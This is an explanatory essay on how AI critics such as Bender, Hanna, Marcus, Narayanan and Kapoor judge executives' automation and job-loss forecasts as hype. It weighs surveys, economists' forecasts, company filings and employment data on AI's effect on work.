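# How AI skeptics and AI ethics scholars respond to automation forecasts as hype

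## Which forecasts are called hype, and who says so?

For several years, executives at AI companies and some researchers have made automation forecasts, which predict how much human work AI will be able to do, or will actually do, by a given date. Several scholars call the boldest of these forecasts hype. The best known of these critics are the linguist Emily Bender, the sociologist Alex Hanna, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, and the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. Their reasons differ a good deal, so a forecast that avoids one objection may still be open to another.

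In May 2025 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* column that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10 and 20% within one to five years. US unemployment was then a little over 4%. Amodei already knew the usual reply, which Axios gave as "You're just hyping it up", and said that skeptics should ask themselves what happens if the warnings are right. The five years run to May 2030, so most of the window is still open. Because the claim is about what *could* happen, it wouldn't be strictly refuted even if neither outcome occurred by then.

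Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, went further in a February 2026 interview with Roula Khalaf, the editor of the Financial Times. He expected "human-level performance on most, if not all, professional tasks". The Decoder's *Microsoft AI CEO* article quotes him as saying that, for people who work at a computer, such as lawyers, accountants, project managers and marketers, "most of those tasks will be fully automated by an AI" within 12 to 18 months. That puts the deadline between February and August 2027.

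Suleyman spoke of tasks, but TechSpot reported that he expected AI to replace most white-collar *jobs*, directly above a post in which the Financial Times wrote "most of the tasks". Fortune (2026) gave law and business graduates 18 months until they are "out of luck". At least some of the exaggeration therefore came from the press coverage, including TechSpot's change from "tasks" to "jobs".

### What the words mean

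An accountant's job combines tasks, which are single pieces of work such as matching a month's bank statement against the ledger or drafting a tax return, with responsibility for the result. The accountant decides what to do about a payment that nobody can explain, and answers to the client if the return is wrong. Software that does most of the tasks might shrink the job, change it or end it, and Suleyman's sentence doesn't specify which. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (2026) makes the same distinction for the whole economy, saying that AI is poised to take over many tasks within jobs, but perhaps not the jobs themselves.

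Accounting is fully automatable once machines can do the whole occupation better and more cheaply than accountants can. Full automation is the point when every occupation is fully automatable. This definition covers only what machines can do, so firms might still employ accountants for years afterwards.

Deployment makes a capability available, as when a vendor puts a bookkeeping agent on sale and an accounting firm switches it on. Diffusion is the spread of that agent into regular use. Firms have to rearrange who checks what, change how they bill and find another way to train juniors, and regulators have to accept the result. Mark Zuckerberg's prediction in January 2025 that Meta would probably have an AI able to work as a mid-level engineer that year was about capability. Amodei's prediction is about payrolls, so it depends on both capability and diffusion within five years.

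*The AI Con* (Bender and Hanna, 2025) defines hype as exaggerating the value of something that people are told they must buy or invest in early or miss out on. All five critics object to something slightly broader, which is claims about a technology that go beyond the evidence and benefit those who sell or fund it. A claim must do both to count as hype. For example, a vendor is hyping its agent if it has tested the agent only on bank statements but advertises it as a replacement for the accounts department. An economist with nothing to sell who forecasts the wrong date is mistaken but is not hyping. A vendor's financial interest alone doesn't make its forecast hype either, because the forecast may turn out to be right.

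### What AI researchers expect

The largest set of forecasts from people who mostly do not run AI companies dates from autumn 2023, when Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in six leading AI venues the year before (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). They asked 774 of them when full automation would be feasible, and each respondent gave three pairs of years and probabilities. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The average reaches a 10% chance in 2037 and a 50% chance in 2116, 86 years after Amodei's window closes.

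Grace and colleagues also asked 1,714 researchers from the same pool when unaided machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers. The averaged forecast gives a 10% chance of this by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, which may be less useful to a critic of Amodei.

The gap of about 70 years is strange, because a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, or nearly every one. Both questions included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption", so slow adoption shouldn't explain the gap. Grace and colleagues admit that they don't know what does. Respondents who got the occupations question had first considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers one at a time, which may have led them to give later dates. Or they may have read adoption into the question despite the instruction. That mistake is easy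 to make. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the whole field, describes the 2116 figure as requiring economic deployment, which the survey's wording rules out.

Smaller changes of wording also mattered. Researchers asked to name a year for a given probability put an even chance of machines mastering all tasks 17 years away, while those asked to name a probability for a given year put it 34 years away. Because the answers shifted this much with wording, 2116 is weak evidence against an executive's forecast, and 2047 is not much stronger evidence for it. The survey does support the more modest conclusion that in 2023 AI researchers as a group thought full automation within a few years was unlikely but not absurd.

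Their forecasts also changed quickly. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the date for all tasks moved 13 years earlier and the date for all occupations moved 48 years earlier. According to the 2026 review, the 2023 survey was still the most recent large one of its kind. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, has since reported a newer survey of AI researchers, more than half of whom favour slowing or stopping frontier AI development.

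*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports more recent forecasts, made in April and May 2026 by a smaller standing panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers. The panelists considered an AI that outperforms a strong professional (the 90th percentile) on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050, with a one-in-four chance that it comes by 2039. Excluding physical work should make the date earlier, but requiring most experts to agree should make it later.

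Some evidence suggests that experts still underestimate the pace of AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts about AI capabilities and found that AI experts had expected slower progress than occurred, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Todd is not a neutral scorer, since he argued in 2025 that there was a significant chance of human-level AI by 2030, but he also rated his own forecasts as too slow. His scores measure AI capabilities and provide little evidence about employment.

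### Why the charge doesn't carry over

Suppose that Amodei's forecast is hype. What would follow for the survey? Not much, for two reasons.

The argument from interest holds that a forecast deserves less trust when the people making it profit from its being believed. This at least applies to Amodei and Suleyman, who run businesses that sell the technology. The argument is much weaker against the thousands of researchers surveyed. Some of them work for AI companies or depend on those companies' grants, and the whole field benefits when people think it important. Still, it's hard to see what a respondent would gain by answering 2047 instead of 2080. The serious complaints about the survey concern its wording and its respondents' expertise, which, as Grace and colleagues point out, is in AI research and not in forecasting.

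Amodei and the researchers also make different claims. He predicts lost jobs, while they estimated what machines will be able to do. Many economists accept rapid progress in capability and still reject his unemployment figure. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), 69 economists considered a scenario in which, by 2030, AI outperforms all software engineers and acts at the level of highly competent chief executives. They gave the scenario a 14% chance and forecast 6% unemployment even if it happened. That is far below Amodei's 10 to 20%, though it somewhat understates the loss of work, since people who give up looking for a job don't count as unemployed, and the same economists expected the share of adults in the labour force to fall from 62.6% to 59.1%.

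Many people at Anthropic have expectations similar to Amodei's. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey that asked people how much of their present job AI would be able to do by 2030. Over half of the company's staff put the share at 80% or more, but only one in twenty US workers did. The gap may reflect insight from seeing the systems early, or the outlook of people who chose to work at Anthropic and have a stake in the result. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

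### The critics

Emily Bender is a professor of linguistics at the University of Washington and a co-author of the 2021 paper that nicknamed large language models "stochastic parrots". Alex Hanna is director of research at the Distributed AI Research Institute and used to work on Google's Ethical AI team. Since 2022 they have criticized inflated claims about AI on a podcast, *Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000*. They mainly argue that automation forecasts sell products and weaken workers. They think machines won't replace most people, but that talk of replacement helps employers turn stable careers into gig work. The jacket copy of their book gives "LOL" as the answer to whether AI will replace all our jobs, even those of doctors and teachers. They finished the book in late 2024, before Amodei's interview, so their argument is against automation forecasts in general and is not a reply to him.

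Bender and Hanna also object to the vocabulary. They call "AI" a marketing term that lumps together software for separate purposes: making decisions about people, classifying images, recommending films, transcribing or translating, and generating text and pictures. They would rather say "automation" and ask what a given system automates. Unlike the argument from interest, this objection applies to the survey of researchers by Grace and colleagues, which collected estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe as well as dates. Bender and Hanna dismiss such estimates as fantasy. The objection is weaker against the dates, because one can ask whether a machine can do a truck driver's work better and more cheaply, and eventually check, without using the word "intelligence".

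Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, argues on technical grounds that systems built on large language models are too unreliable to take over most jobs, because they state falsehoods with confidence and make mistakes on cases unlike those in their training data. He does not rule out machines that match people, but in *Rebooting AI* (2019) he and the computer scientist Ernest Davis argued that building them would take different methods, which combine learning from data with explicit knowledge and reasoning. His claim about unreliability is more vulnerable to new evidence than the other critics' claims, because each gain in reliability weakens it.

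Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, both of Princeton University, argue that the effects of AI will come slowly even if its capabilities advance fast. They call this view "normal technology". They compare AI to electricity or the internet, which makes it transformative, but gradual in its effects and open to human direction. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they describe a long causal chain from a better model to a changed society, with people and institutions able to intervene along the way. For this reason, they say, people should not adopt their view because a model disappoints or abandon it because of a breakthrough.

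That makes the position robust but rather hard to test. They concede that many readers find it almost tautological, and they decline to describe the world of 2035 or 2045. But they do predict that 2027 will be pretty much like 2025. Suleyman's deadline falls in the same year, so at least one of these predictions should soon look wrong.

### Who is a skeptic?

Journalists tend to call all five "AI skeptics". The term fits Bender and Hanna best because they doubt that "AI" names a coherent thing, but it is too mild, since they also think the public is being conned. Marcus is skeptical of a particular method and of the dates people attach to it.

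Narayanan and Kapoor reject the label "skeptic". They write in *AI as Normal Technology* that their view could count as skeptical only "in the Silicon Valley bubble", and they place their expectations for AI's effect on labour toward the aggressive end of what economists in the field believe. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote to a machine-learning conference in Seoul, Narayanan (2026) compared AI to the industrial revolution and said, "We're not AI skeptics." He expects the jobs of the future to be radically different, but he denies that any laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. He includes recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates AI research and each system speeds up the making of the next. A chart from the Carnegie Endowment, a policy research institute, classes the pair as "the patient" and Amodei and Suleyman as "the alarmed", which seems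 about right.

Some of the confusion comes from the title of Narayanan and Kapoor's 2024 book, *AI Snake Oil*, which refers to the fake medicines that American pedlars once sold. The book argued that "AI" covers technologies that succeed and fail for different reasons. Its harshest chapters dealt with predictive AI, software said to predict what an individual will do, such as which defendant will reoffend or which applicant will make a good employee. Narayanan and Kapoor argued that much of this software does not work and perhaps cannot. They judged generative AI, the kind behind chatbots, to be useful and quickly improving, though unreliable and easy to misuse. Mass unemployment was not the book's main subject, so citing it as a rebuttal of Amodei goes beyond what it argued.

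Their newsletter was also called *AI Snake Oil* until September 2025, when they renamed it *AI as Normal Technology*. They explained that the project had been about the present-day and near-term effects of AI, and that they were now turning to the medium term. They did not retract their earlier criticism. In the post announcing the change, they still complained of hype and reported that people in charge of AI strategy in various industries had begun to second-guess their own sensible plans because of it.

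## Do job-loss forecasts serve the companies that make them?

It seems odd for a company to warn that its own product will put people out of work. The argument from interest explains why executives might do so anyway, and why the public should discount what they say. Its steps are:

1. People who make bold automation forecasts gain if others believe them.
2. The gain comes through investors who buy shares, customers who buy the product, employers who plan around it and lawmakers who consult its makers.
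3. The evidence they offer is thin.
4. Their forecasts therefore deserve little weight.

Bender and Hanna make the fullest argument that job-loss forecasts serve the companies that make them, and Marcus makes a shorter one. The argument is also popular with people who are otherwise enthusiastic about AI. *An AI 'godfather' says CEOs hyping job loss are 'extremely destructive'* (Angelo, 2026) quotes Yann LeCun, Meta's former head of AI, as saying "Don't listen to CEOs", because they have a vested interest in making their products look powerful. He would rather people listened to economists.

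### How a warning can sell

Bender and Hanna think hype about AI sells products and links the sale to an old fantasy about thinking machines. The fantasy can be pleasant or frightening, and they argue that both versions help the sellers, because a machine that could end civilisation must be very powerful. Olson (2026), in *AI’s White Collar Wipeout Is All Part of the Hype*, applies the same idea to employment. In 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, was talking about existential risk. Olson thinks "AI as a job killer" has since replaced it as the fear used to sell AI.

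The argument that job-loss forecasts serve the companies that make them doesn't assume that anyone is lying. Bender and Hanna accept that some sellers seem to believe their own marketing, but they don't think this makes much difference.

Bender and Hanna point to large investments in AI companies. Microsoft announced a plan in January 2023 to put $10 billion into OpenAI, and Microsoft and the chipmaker Nvidia put $1.3 billion into Inflection AI, Suleyman's start-up at the time. In the second quarter of 2024, AI and machine-learning companies received $27.1 billion, nearly half of all venture capital invested that quarter. Bender and Hanna see a precedent in the 1950s and 1960s, when the founders of the field made huge claims on little evidence to win Cold War military funding.

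Customers hear that competitors will overtake them if they wait to adopt AI. *The Big Tech Oligarchs' War Against Workers* (2025), a Senate HELP Committee report by Senator Bernie Sanders's staff, collects several examples of vendors that openly market their products as replacements for workers. Artisan urges businesses to "stop hiring humans". Mechanize, a start-up, calls its potential market "absurdly large", citing the total income that workers earn.

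Bender and Hanna describe a Senate forum in late 2023 that Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, began by asking the guests, including a co-founder of Anthropic, how likely they thought AI was to bring doom. Bender and Hanna argue that such questions draw attention away from people whom automated systems already harm, such as Robert Williams, whom Detroit police arrested in front of his daughters after face-recognition software falsely matched him. Their example concerns catastrophe, though, and a senator who worries about unemployment is worrying about a harm that ordinary people do experience.

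Marcus (2026), in *9 reasons AI isn’t going to take your job (yet)*, suggests that executives who warn of mass unemployment may want to raise the value of their companies, or may be "covering their bases" in case it happens. A warning given for the second reason is useful even if nobody believes it, because the executive can point to it later. That motive would also lead an executive to warn about an outcome he privately thought unlikely.

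### What Anthropic told investors

If automation forecasts help to sell shares, they are likely to appear in a prospectus. On October 26, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that US companies submit before selling shares to the public. In *The AI Jobpocalypse Isn’t Nigh*, Scherer (2026) quotes the key passage, in which Anthropic estimates that knowledge workers' output "represented more than $40 trillion in economic value globally in 2025".

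Two months earlier, when the press was reporting a figure of $30 trillion, Nolan (2026) explained in *Anthropic wants investors to believe its ‘total addressable market’* that a total addressable market is the yearly revenue a company would have if it captured every possible sale. A software firm would normally count what businesses spend on software. Alex Brunicki, a venture capitalist, told Nolan that a company whose product does the work from start to finish can instead count the labour market for that work. Anthropic's revenue was then running at about $65 billion a year, less than 0.2% of $40 trillion.

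Brunicki expected professional investors to build their own models and treat the figure as a mission statement, while small investors might take it at face value. Some analysts were more critical. Fred Hickey, who writes an investment newsletter, called the $30 trillion version nonsense because the US economy produces about $32.5 trillion a year.

Scherer thinks $40 trillion is more than twice the true value of knowledge work worldwide. US wages and salaries come to about $12 trillion a year. He assumes, generously, that knowledge workers earn two-thirds of that, or $8 trillion, and that the US accounts for 43% of such work worldwide, which gives $18.6 trillion. He admits this is rough. His estimate also counts only wages, and work can be worth more to an employer than the wage, so part of the gap may come from different meanings of "economic value".

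The filing partly supports the argument that these forecasts serve the companies that make them. By Scherer's account, Anthropic had nearly $1 trillion of future spending commitments to cover, and a large figure for the value of office work makes that look less alarming. But the passage describes the near-term opportunity as making workers "meaningfully more productive", and doesn't predict that AI will replace them. Scherer reads it as a claim that Anthropic's technology could do virtually all knowledge work, which goes further than the words he quotes.

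The tone of Anthropic's S-1 also doesn't fit a company that sells through fear. Mowshowitz (2026), who takes the dangers of AI very seriously, complains in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing, that Anthropic plays them down and tries to sound as much like a normal company as possible. If alarm sells shares, it's hard to see why Anthropic would tone it down for investors.

### Asking what a system automates

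Bender and Hanna's objection to the term "AI" supports the claim that the evidence is thin. They point out that calculators do arithmetic far better than people, but nobody sells them as AI. Sellers use the label when they profit from a comparison with people. Once the label covers everything from photo software to chatbots, each product's success makes the others look more capable. People who have used a fluent chatbot may then more readily trust different software to decide who gets welfare benefits.

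A forecast about "AI and jobs" can lead people to mistakenly treat good results in programming as a reason to expect the replacement of home health aides, who lift and wash people. Bender and Hanna advise people to ask what a system automates and who profits, and to check the sources behind the claim. They accept some products by these tests, including spell-checkers and software that shows radiologists which parts of a scan need the closest look.

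Most of the failures in their opening chapter date from 2017 to 2023. One is Galactica, a model for scientific text that Meta withdrew after three days because it invented citations. These cases show that companies have oversold their products before, but the cases are weak evidence about what AI systems can do in 2026.

### The Senate's 97 million jobs

One of the most striking job-loss estimates of 2025 came from critics of the technology companies. In October, Senator Bernie Sanders's staff on the Senate Health, Education, Labor and Pensions Committee estimated, with help from ChatGPT, that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million US jobs within ten years.

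The staff started with a government database that breaks occupations down into tasks. It had detailed entries for 774 occupations, with 15,638 tasks. They asked GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, to classify each task as impossible to automate within ten years, automatable with a human involved, partly automatable or fully automatable. The question covered automation by robots and other machines as well as chatbots. They then combined the ratings into a score for each occupation, counting core tasks twice as much as supplementary ones.

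The staff then converted each score into a percentage of workers displaced, without giving the formula, and multiplied it by the number of people in the occupation in 2023. For accountants, the percentage was 64, or 992,214 of roughly 1.55 million jobs. Fast food and counter workers would lose 89% of their jobs, and truck drivers 47%. The total was 97 million lost jobs. The staff warned that "no one knows exactly what will happen" and that the analysis shared all of ChatGPT's limitations, but they still reported job losses to the last digit.

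Bender and Hanna criticized the estimate in the Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 episode *You Talked to Workers for This Labor Research... Right?* (2025), with Sophie Song, a researcher at Hanna's institute. Bender called the ratings "fake data". GPT-4.1 had produced plausible answers to 15,638 questions about the future without observing anyone at work or testing a machine on any of the tasks.

They also objected to inferring job losses from the share of tasks AI can do, since software that does 64% of accountants' tasks needn't eliminate 64% of accountants. This is probably the most damaging objection, because it would hold even if all of GPT-4.1's ratings were correct. Bender gave the example of workers who have to be present and responsible, and who do particular tasks only as the need arises. Song added that the International Labour Organization, the UN's agency for work, had used a similar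 measure of exposure and concluded that AI would assist with most jobs rather than replace them.

Song's main complaint was that the staff hadn't asked any workers, even though truck drivers have a large union that would gladly have talked to them. The staff instead quoted Amodei, Elon Musk and the consultancy McKinsey, and borrowed their rating method from a paper by OpenAI researchers. Bender called the result "criti-hype", the historian Lee Vinsel's word for criticism that makes its target seem more powerful. All three liked many of the staff's proposed policies but regretted that they were based on such a number.

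Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, objected that Americans leave or lose 480 to 720 million jobs in a normal decade anyway. Hanna replied that ordinary turnover is different from losing jobs for good, which seems right. But she agreed with him that such estimates are fragile. He had found that a small change in method between two earlier studies cut the predicted job loss from 47% to 9%.

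Sanders has no AI to sell, so the argument that forecasts serve their makers' interests hardly applies to his staff's forecast, although the forecast may help him win support for his policies. It can still be hype, because it goes beyond the evidence and makes the companies whose products it describes look good. Bender and Hanna's best objections are to its method, and they would apply equally to a forecast from Microsoft.

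### Acting on a forecast before it comes true

A forecast can leave people without work even if the technology falls short, because employers who believe it may stop hiring. Employers who doubt the forecast may still benefit from it, since employees who think software could soon replace them are less likely to ask for a raise. Song described employers who lay people off and later rehire them into more demeaning or less skilled jobs built around new technology. She gave no figures for how often this happens.

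Critics' favourite example is Klarna, a company that lets shoppers pay in instalments. In early 2024 it announced that AI agents were doing the work of 700 people in customer service, and it froze hiring. By the spring of 2025 it had decided that at least some of the work needed "real humans" and was hiring again. Marcus calls this the Klarna Effect. His article first said that Klarna had laid off workers whose jobs AI could do, which Fortune corrected because Klarna had frozen hiring but made no layoffs. The partial reversal shows that Klarna had replaced too much human work with AI, but the agents may still have been useful. The people who lost out are hard to count because they are the ones Klarna would otherwise have hired.

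Block, the payments company run by Jack Dorsey, made mass layoffs. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse* lists it with Coinbase, Pinterest and Shopify among the companies that linked job cuts to what AI can do. Marcus reports another interpretation, that Dorsey wanted to win back investors after the share price fell, and suggests that AI is often a "fig leaf" for weak results or earlier overhiring. Both explanations could be true of Block. It's difficult to choose between them without evidence of how much of the laid-off employees' work AI now does, which Marcus doesn't offer.

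AI can also cause layoffs because it is expensive. Meta let nearly 8,000 people go after projecting that it would spend at least $125 billion on AI infrastructure and equipment for the year. Sophia Velastegui, formerly Microsoft's chief AI officer, told Axios that layoffs can offset such costs, and that AI is becoming the convenient explanation for any cut. Song said much the same about Amazon. In these cases companies cut jobs because managers expect AI to pay off later, even if it can't yet do the work.

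LeCun also worries about students, some of whom he says are depressed because they have read that AI will take their jobs and then wipe out humanity. Angelo found no research on how the warnings affect high school students, but cites a ZipRecruiter study in which new graduates were considering freelance work, the trades or their own businesses instead of full-time jobs. Some of these graduates may give up good careers needlessly if the forecasts are wrong, but will have benefited from the warning if the forecasts are right. This harm can't be used as evidence against the forecasts, because it occurs only if they are wrong.

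### What a motive can show

Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance of mass white-collar unemployment by 2030, and then hears an executive predict it. If executives would predict it whether or not it was coming, the prediction isn't evidence either way, and she should stay at 10%. If they are twice as likely to predict it when it is coming, she should move up to about 18%. She shouldn't go below 10% in either case, because a motive for making a prediction can cancel its value as evidence but isn't evidence that the prediction is false.

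Amodei's financial interest also has no bearing on other people's testimony. The economists whom LeCun recommends doubt that unemployment will reach the levels Amodei forecasts, and their reasons don't depend on whether he has shares to sell.

The disagreement between the two leading companies is a bigger problem for the argument that these forecasts are self-serving. In May 2026 Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, told a Vatican conference there was "a real possibility" that AI would displace human labour on a very large scale. In the same week Altman said he was "delighted to be wrong" about entry-level office jobs, since he had expected AI to eliminate more of them by then. Anthropic plausibly gains by making its models sound powerful, and OpenAI by calming customers and politicians. But if the warning and the reassurance are equally self-serving, self-interest is no reason to discount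 one more than the other. Critics would need to predict from each company's interests what it will say, and to whom. Anthropic warned the Vatican's guests about job losses and talked to investors about productivity, which is nearly the reverse of the obvious prediction that companies will promise investors replacement and reassure everyone else.

Critics have interests too. Bender and Hanna sell a book called *The AI Con* and host a podcast about AI hype, and Marcus has written six books, including *Taming Silicon Valley*. The money is trivial compared with a share offering, but a scholar known for one position also has a professional reason to keep it. To be consistent, anyone who dismisses Amodei because of his motives should discount the critics' claims somewhat too.

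The argument is more defensible when it treats a company's interest as a reason to ask for better evidence. By that standard, a company's findings deserve more weight when they are inconvenient for it. Marcus uses Anthropic's own research to point out that actual use of AI covers only a small fraction of what the company thinks possible. Anthropic's *Scenarios for our Economic Future* models the US economy of 2030 and finds that unemployment stays within its historical range even if AI doubles the normal rate of growth. Knowledge workers' wages and job prospects suffer only in its scenarios with faster growth than any in history. These findings are much milder than what Anthropic's chief executive has been saying.

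Findings that suit the company publishing them need more checking. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report that junior positions make up a smaller share of the company's technical hiring than before, while output per person has risen. By August, AI agents were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. These figures are more useful than an executive's prediction because they describe what has already happened. But a smaller share of junior positions can still mean more junior hires if total hiring grows fast enough, and a company that builds AI agents is far from a typical employer. An outsider would want the number of junior hires each year, and the same figures from firms that buy access to Claude.

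## Why might capable AI not replace most workers soon?

Amodei could be right about what AI will be able to do by 2030 and still be wrong about unemployment. Narayanan and Kapoor explain why in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They expect AI's large economic effects to take decades, because a new capability goes through four stages before it changes how most people work, and a different factor limits the speed of each stage.

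### From the laboratory to the factory floor

The first stage is invention, which produces new methods such as large language models. It is the fastest stage and the one executives talk about most, but researchers tend to concentrate on popular ideas. They neglected neural networks, the basis of today's systems, for decades, and Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the current favourite design, the transformer, may be crowding out alternatives in the same way.

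Turning AI methods into products can take a long time. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned to beat everyone at chess within hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software allowed more driving, which produced better data, but the process took over two decades because engineers couldn't let the cars learn by crashing. Office work is less dangerous, but much of the knowledge it requires isn't written down, so developers may have to repeat the process in each industry or even each firm.

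In the third stage, early adoption, people learn to use the product. *AI as Normal Technology*, the pair's newsletter, reported in September 2025 that fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users had been using its "thinking" models on any given day, almost a year after their release. Use then rose sharply when OpenAI made ChatGPT choose the model automatically. The example supports their distinction between deployment and diffusion, but also shows that one product change can sometimes remove a barrier to diffusion.

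The last stage is adaptation, in which organisations, laws and professional norms change. Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is the electric factory. The economic historian Paul David found that the productivity gains from electricity did not appear in the statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station. Owners gained little when they replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and left the rest of the factory alone. The gains came when they redesigned the whole layout around production lines, which required new buildings and new ways of controlling the work. The new layout also gave workers more autonomy, so owners had to hire and train differently. Firms worked out these changes by experiment.

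Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because they had to reorganize their layouts and work around them. Narayanan and Kapoor say that adapting to AI will also take time, so their forecast would hold even if new AI methods could be invented arbitrarily fast.

*AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, disputes Narayanan and Kapoor's choice of the personal computer as a precedent for generative AI. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that 40% of US adults took up generative AI within two years of the first mass-market product, compared with 20% within three years for PCs, but they point out that a PC cost far more and that many AI users barely use it. The reply says that smartphones, search and social media are closer matches, and that these took years, not decades, to take off. It adds that a change can be slow and still differ in kind from every earlier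 one. This second point does not challenge the forecast of slow change, but it weakens the reassurance people take from the example of electricity, because a technology that differs in kind might not create new work as it destroys the old.

### Directing and checking the machines

Narayanan and Kapoor think a growing share of human work will consist of telling AI what to do and controlling how it does it. Narayanan compares the future office worker to a crane operator, who decides where each load goes while the machine does the lifting. The economic reasoning is that once machines can do a task cheaply, the task loses most of its value, and people move to tasks machines can't yet do.

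He uses software engineering as the test case because programmers adopted AI agents early. He divides the job into deciding what to build, writing the code, and delivering it, which includes testing, maintaining and understanding the code well enough to take responsibility for it. AI is reducing the time spent writing code, but he estimates that this was only about a third of the work. If AI did 90% of that third without taking up any of the engineer's time, she would save 30% of her week and could do about 1.4 times as much work. That is a big gain, but far less than the tenfold gain a firm would need to get the same work done with one engineer in ten.

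Even a tenfold productivity gain needn't eliminate jobs if people want enough additional software. Narayanan estimates that earlier programming tools each raised productivity nearly tenfold, while employment in the field grew roughly 10,000-fold. He says demand has also protected translators, whose numbers have stayed fairly stable even though AI nearly matched them a decade ago. But in the 2025 essay, he and Kapoor had listed translators among the few occupations with "substantial job losses". He doesn't address the discrepancy, but official counts of employees may miss freelancers who lose commissions, which might explain it.

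Checking might also require few people, or firms could have AI do that too. The Remote Labor Index, a test of AI on freelance projects, provides some evidence on whether AI can check work. Its developers found that agents did better work when a second AI agent criticized their drafts. But an AI judge the developers built to replace the human graders passed between two and three times as many projects as the humans did. For now, AI is useful for criticizing drafts but too lenient to make the final judgment.

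### How much work AI does now

In 2025 slides for the World Bank, which share the title of the essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan noted that 40% of US adults used generative AI, but that people used it in only 0.5 to 3.5% of work hours. He translated that share of hours into a rise in labour productivity of 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points.

The assumption that connects these ranges isn't in the slides, but dividing the productivity gain by the share of hours in which people use AI gives it. Both 0.125 ÷ 0.5 and 0.875 ÷ 3.5 equal 0.25, so an hour of work with AI must yield about 25% more than an hour without it. At the low end, people use AI in 5 of every 1,000 hours and get 6.25 hours' worth of work done in them, for a total of 1,001.25. At the high end, they use it in 35 hours and the total is 1,008.75. If AI helped twice as much per hour, the gain would still be at most 1.75%.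 The gain therefore depends as much on how many hours people use AI as on how much it helps per hour.

The calculation stops working when agents run unattended, because it counts only the hours in which a person is using AI. It would be nearly meaningless at Anthropic, where agents already work far more hours than people do. Most employers are far from that point. About a quarter of US businesses use AI, though the share is above 60% among computing and publishing firms, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in December 2026. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) found that 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year and 16% used it daily. These figures measure how widely people have taken up AI, so they don't show the difference between a firm where one person drafts emails with a chatbot and one that has reorganised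 its accounts department around agents.

Productivity figures come closer to measuring results. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) reported in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* that output per hour in US nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year before. That is at the low end of the range for the past two years. Growth would probably be faster if AI had already taken over a large share of paid work. But the total could easily hide a gain of the size in Narayanan's slides, because many other things move productivity by a few tenths of a point.

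Labour's share of income looks worse for workers. *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (International Business Times, 2026) puts pay and benefits at 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter, and 2026 may be the first year below half since records began in 1929. The share would fall if software were replacing employees, but it would also fall if profits grew for some other reason while everyone kept their jobs, so the figure is weak evidence of the cause. It shows that workers can receive a smaller share of income without the mass unemployment that Amodei predicts.

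The clearest sign that AI is affecting jobs is among young workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) analysed monthly records up to September 2025 from ADP, the largest US payroll software provider. They found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 16% relative to other occupations, after allowing for shocks to their firms, while employment of experienced workers held steady. The fall was concentrated where AI automates work instead of assisting with it, and it remained when they excluded technology firms. These findings are hard to reconcile with the view that AI has had no effect, or with Narayanan's claim that the data "completely" contradict the idea of AI replacing software engineers. But the fall is also much smaller than the forecast loss of half of all entry-level office jobs.

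More recent figures are similar. Wilkins (2026), in *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*, reports that Goldman Sachs finds AI's effects increasingly visible in marketing, graphic design, customer service and technology. Companies have attributed 208,000 job cuts to AI since May 2023. This total is small compared with ordinary turnover, but it leaves out people whom firms didn't hire because of AI and may include cuts that had other causes.

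### Marcus's case against the machines

In April 2026 Marcus wrote that AI is "jagged", meaning good at some things and bad at others, and that even on tasks it is good at, it makes silly mistakes, some of them hard to spot. An employer can seldom replace a whole person with such a system, because somebody has to do the remaining tasks and catch the errors. Research that fixed these flaws would defeat Marcus's argument, but he thought wider replacement would need radical advances that could be a decade or more away.

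Narayanan's team found that over about two years of model releases, AI agents' accuracy rose sharply but their reliability improved by only five to ten percentage points. The team measured reliability by whether agents behave consistently, cope with small changes, detect their own failures, and fail in ways that people can undo. Accuracy alone does not show whether a firm can use an agent. An agent that scores 70% on a test may succeed every time on 70% of the tasks, or it may have a 30% chance of failing on any of them. A firm can use the first agent by giving it only the tasks it can do, but the second is close to useless without supervision.

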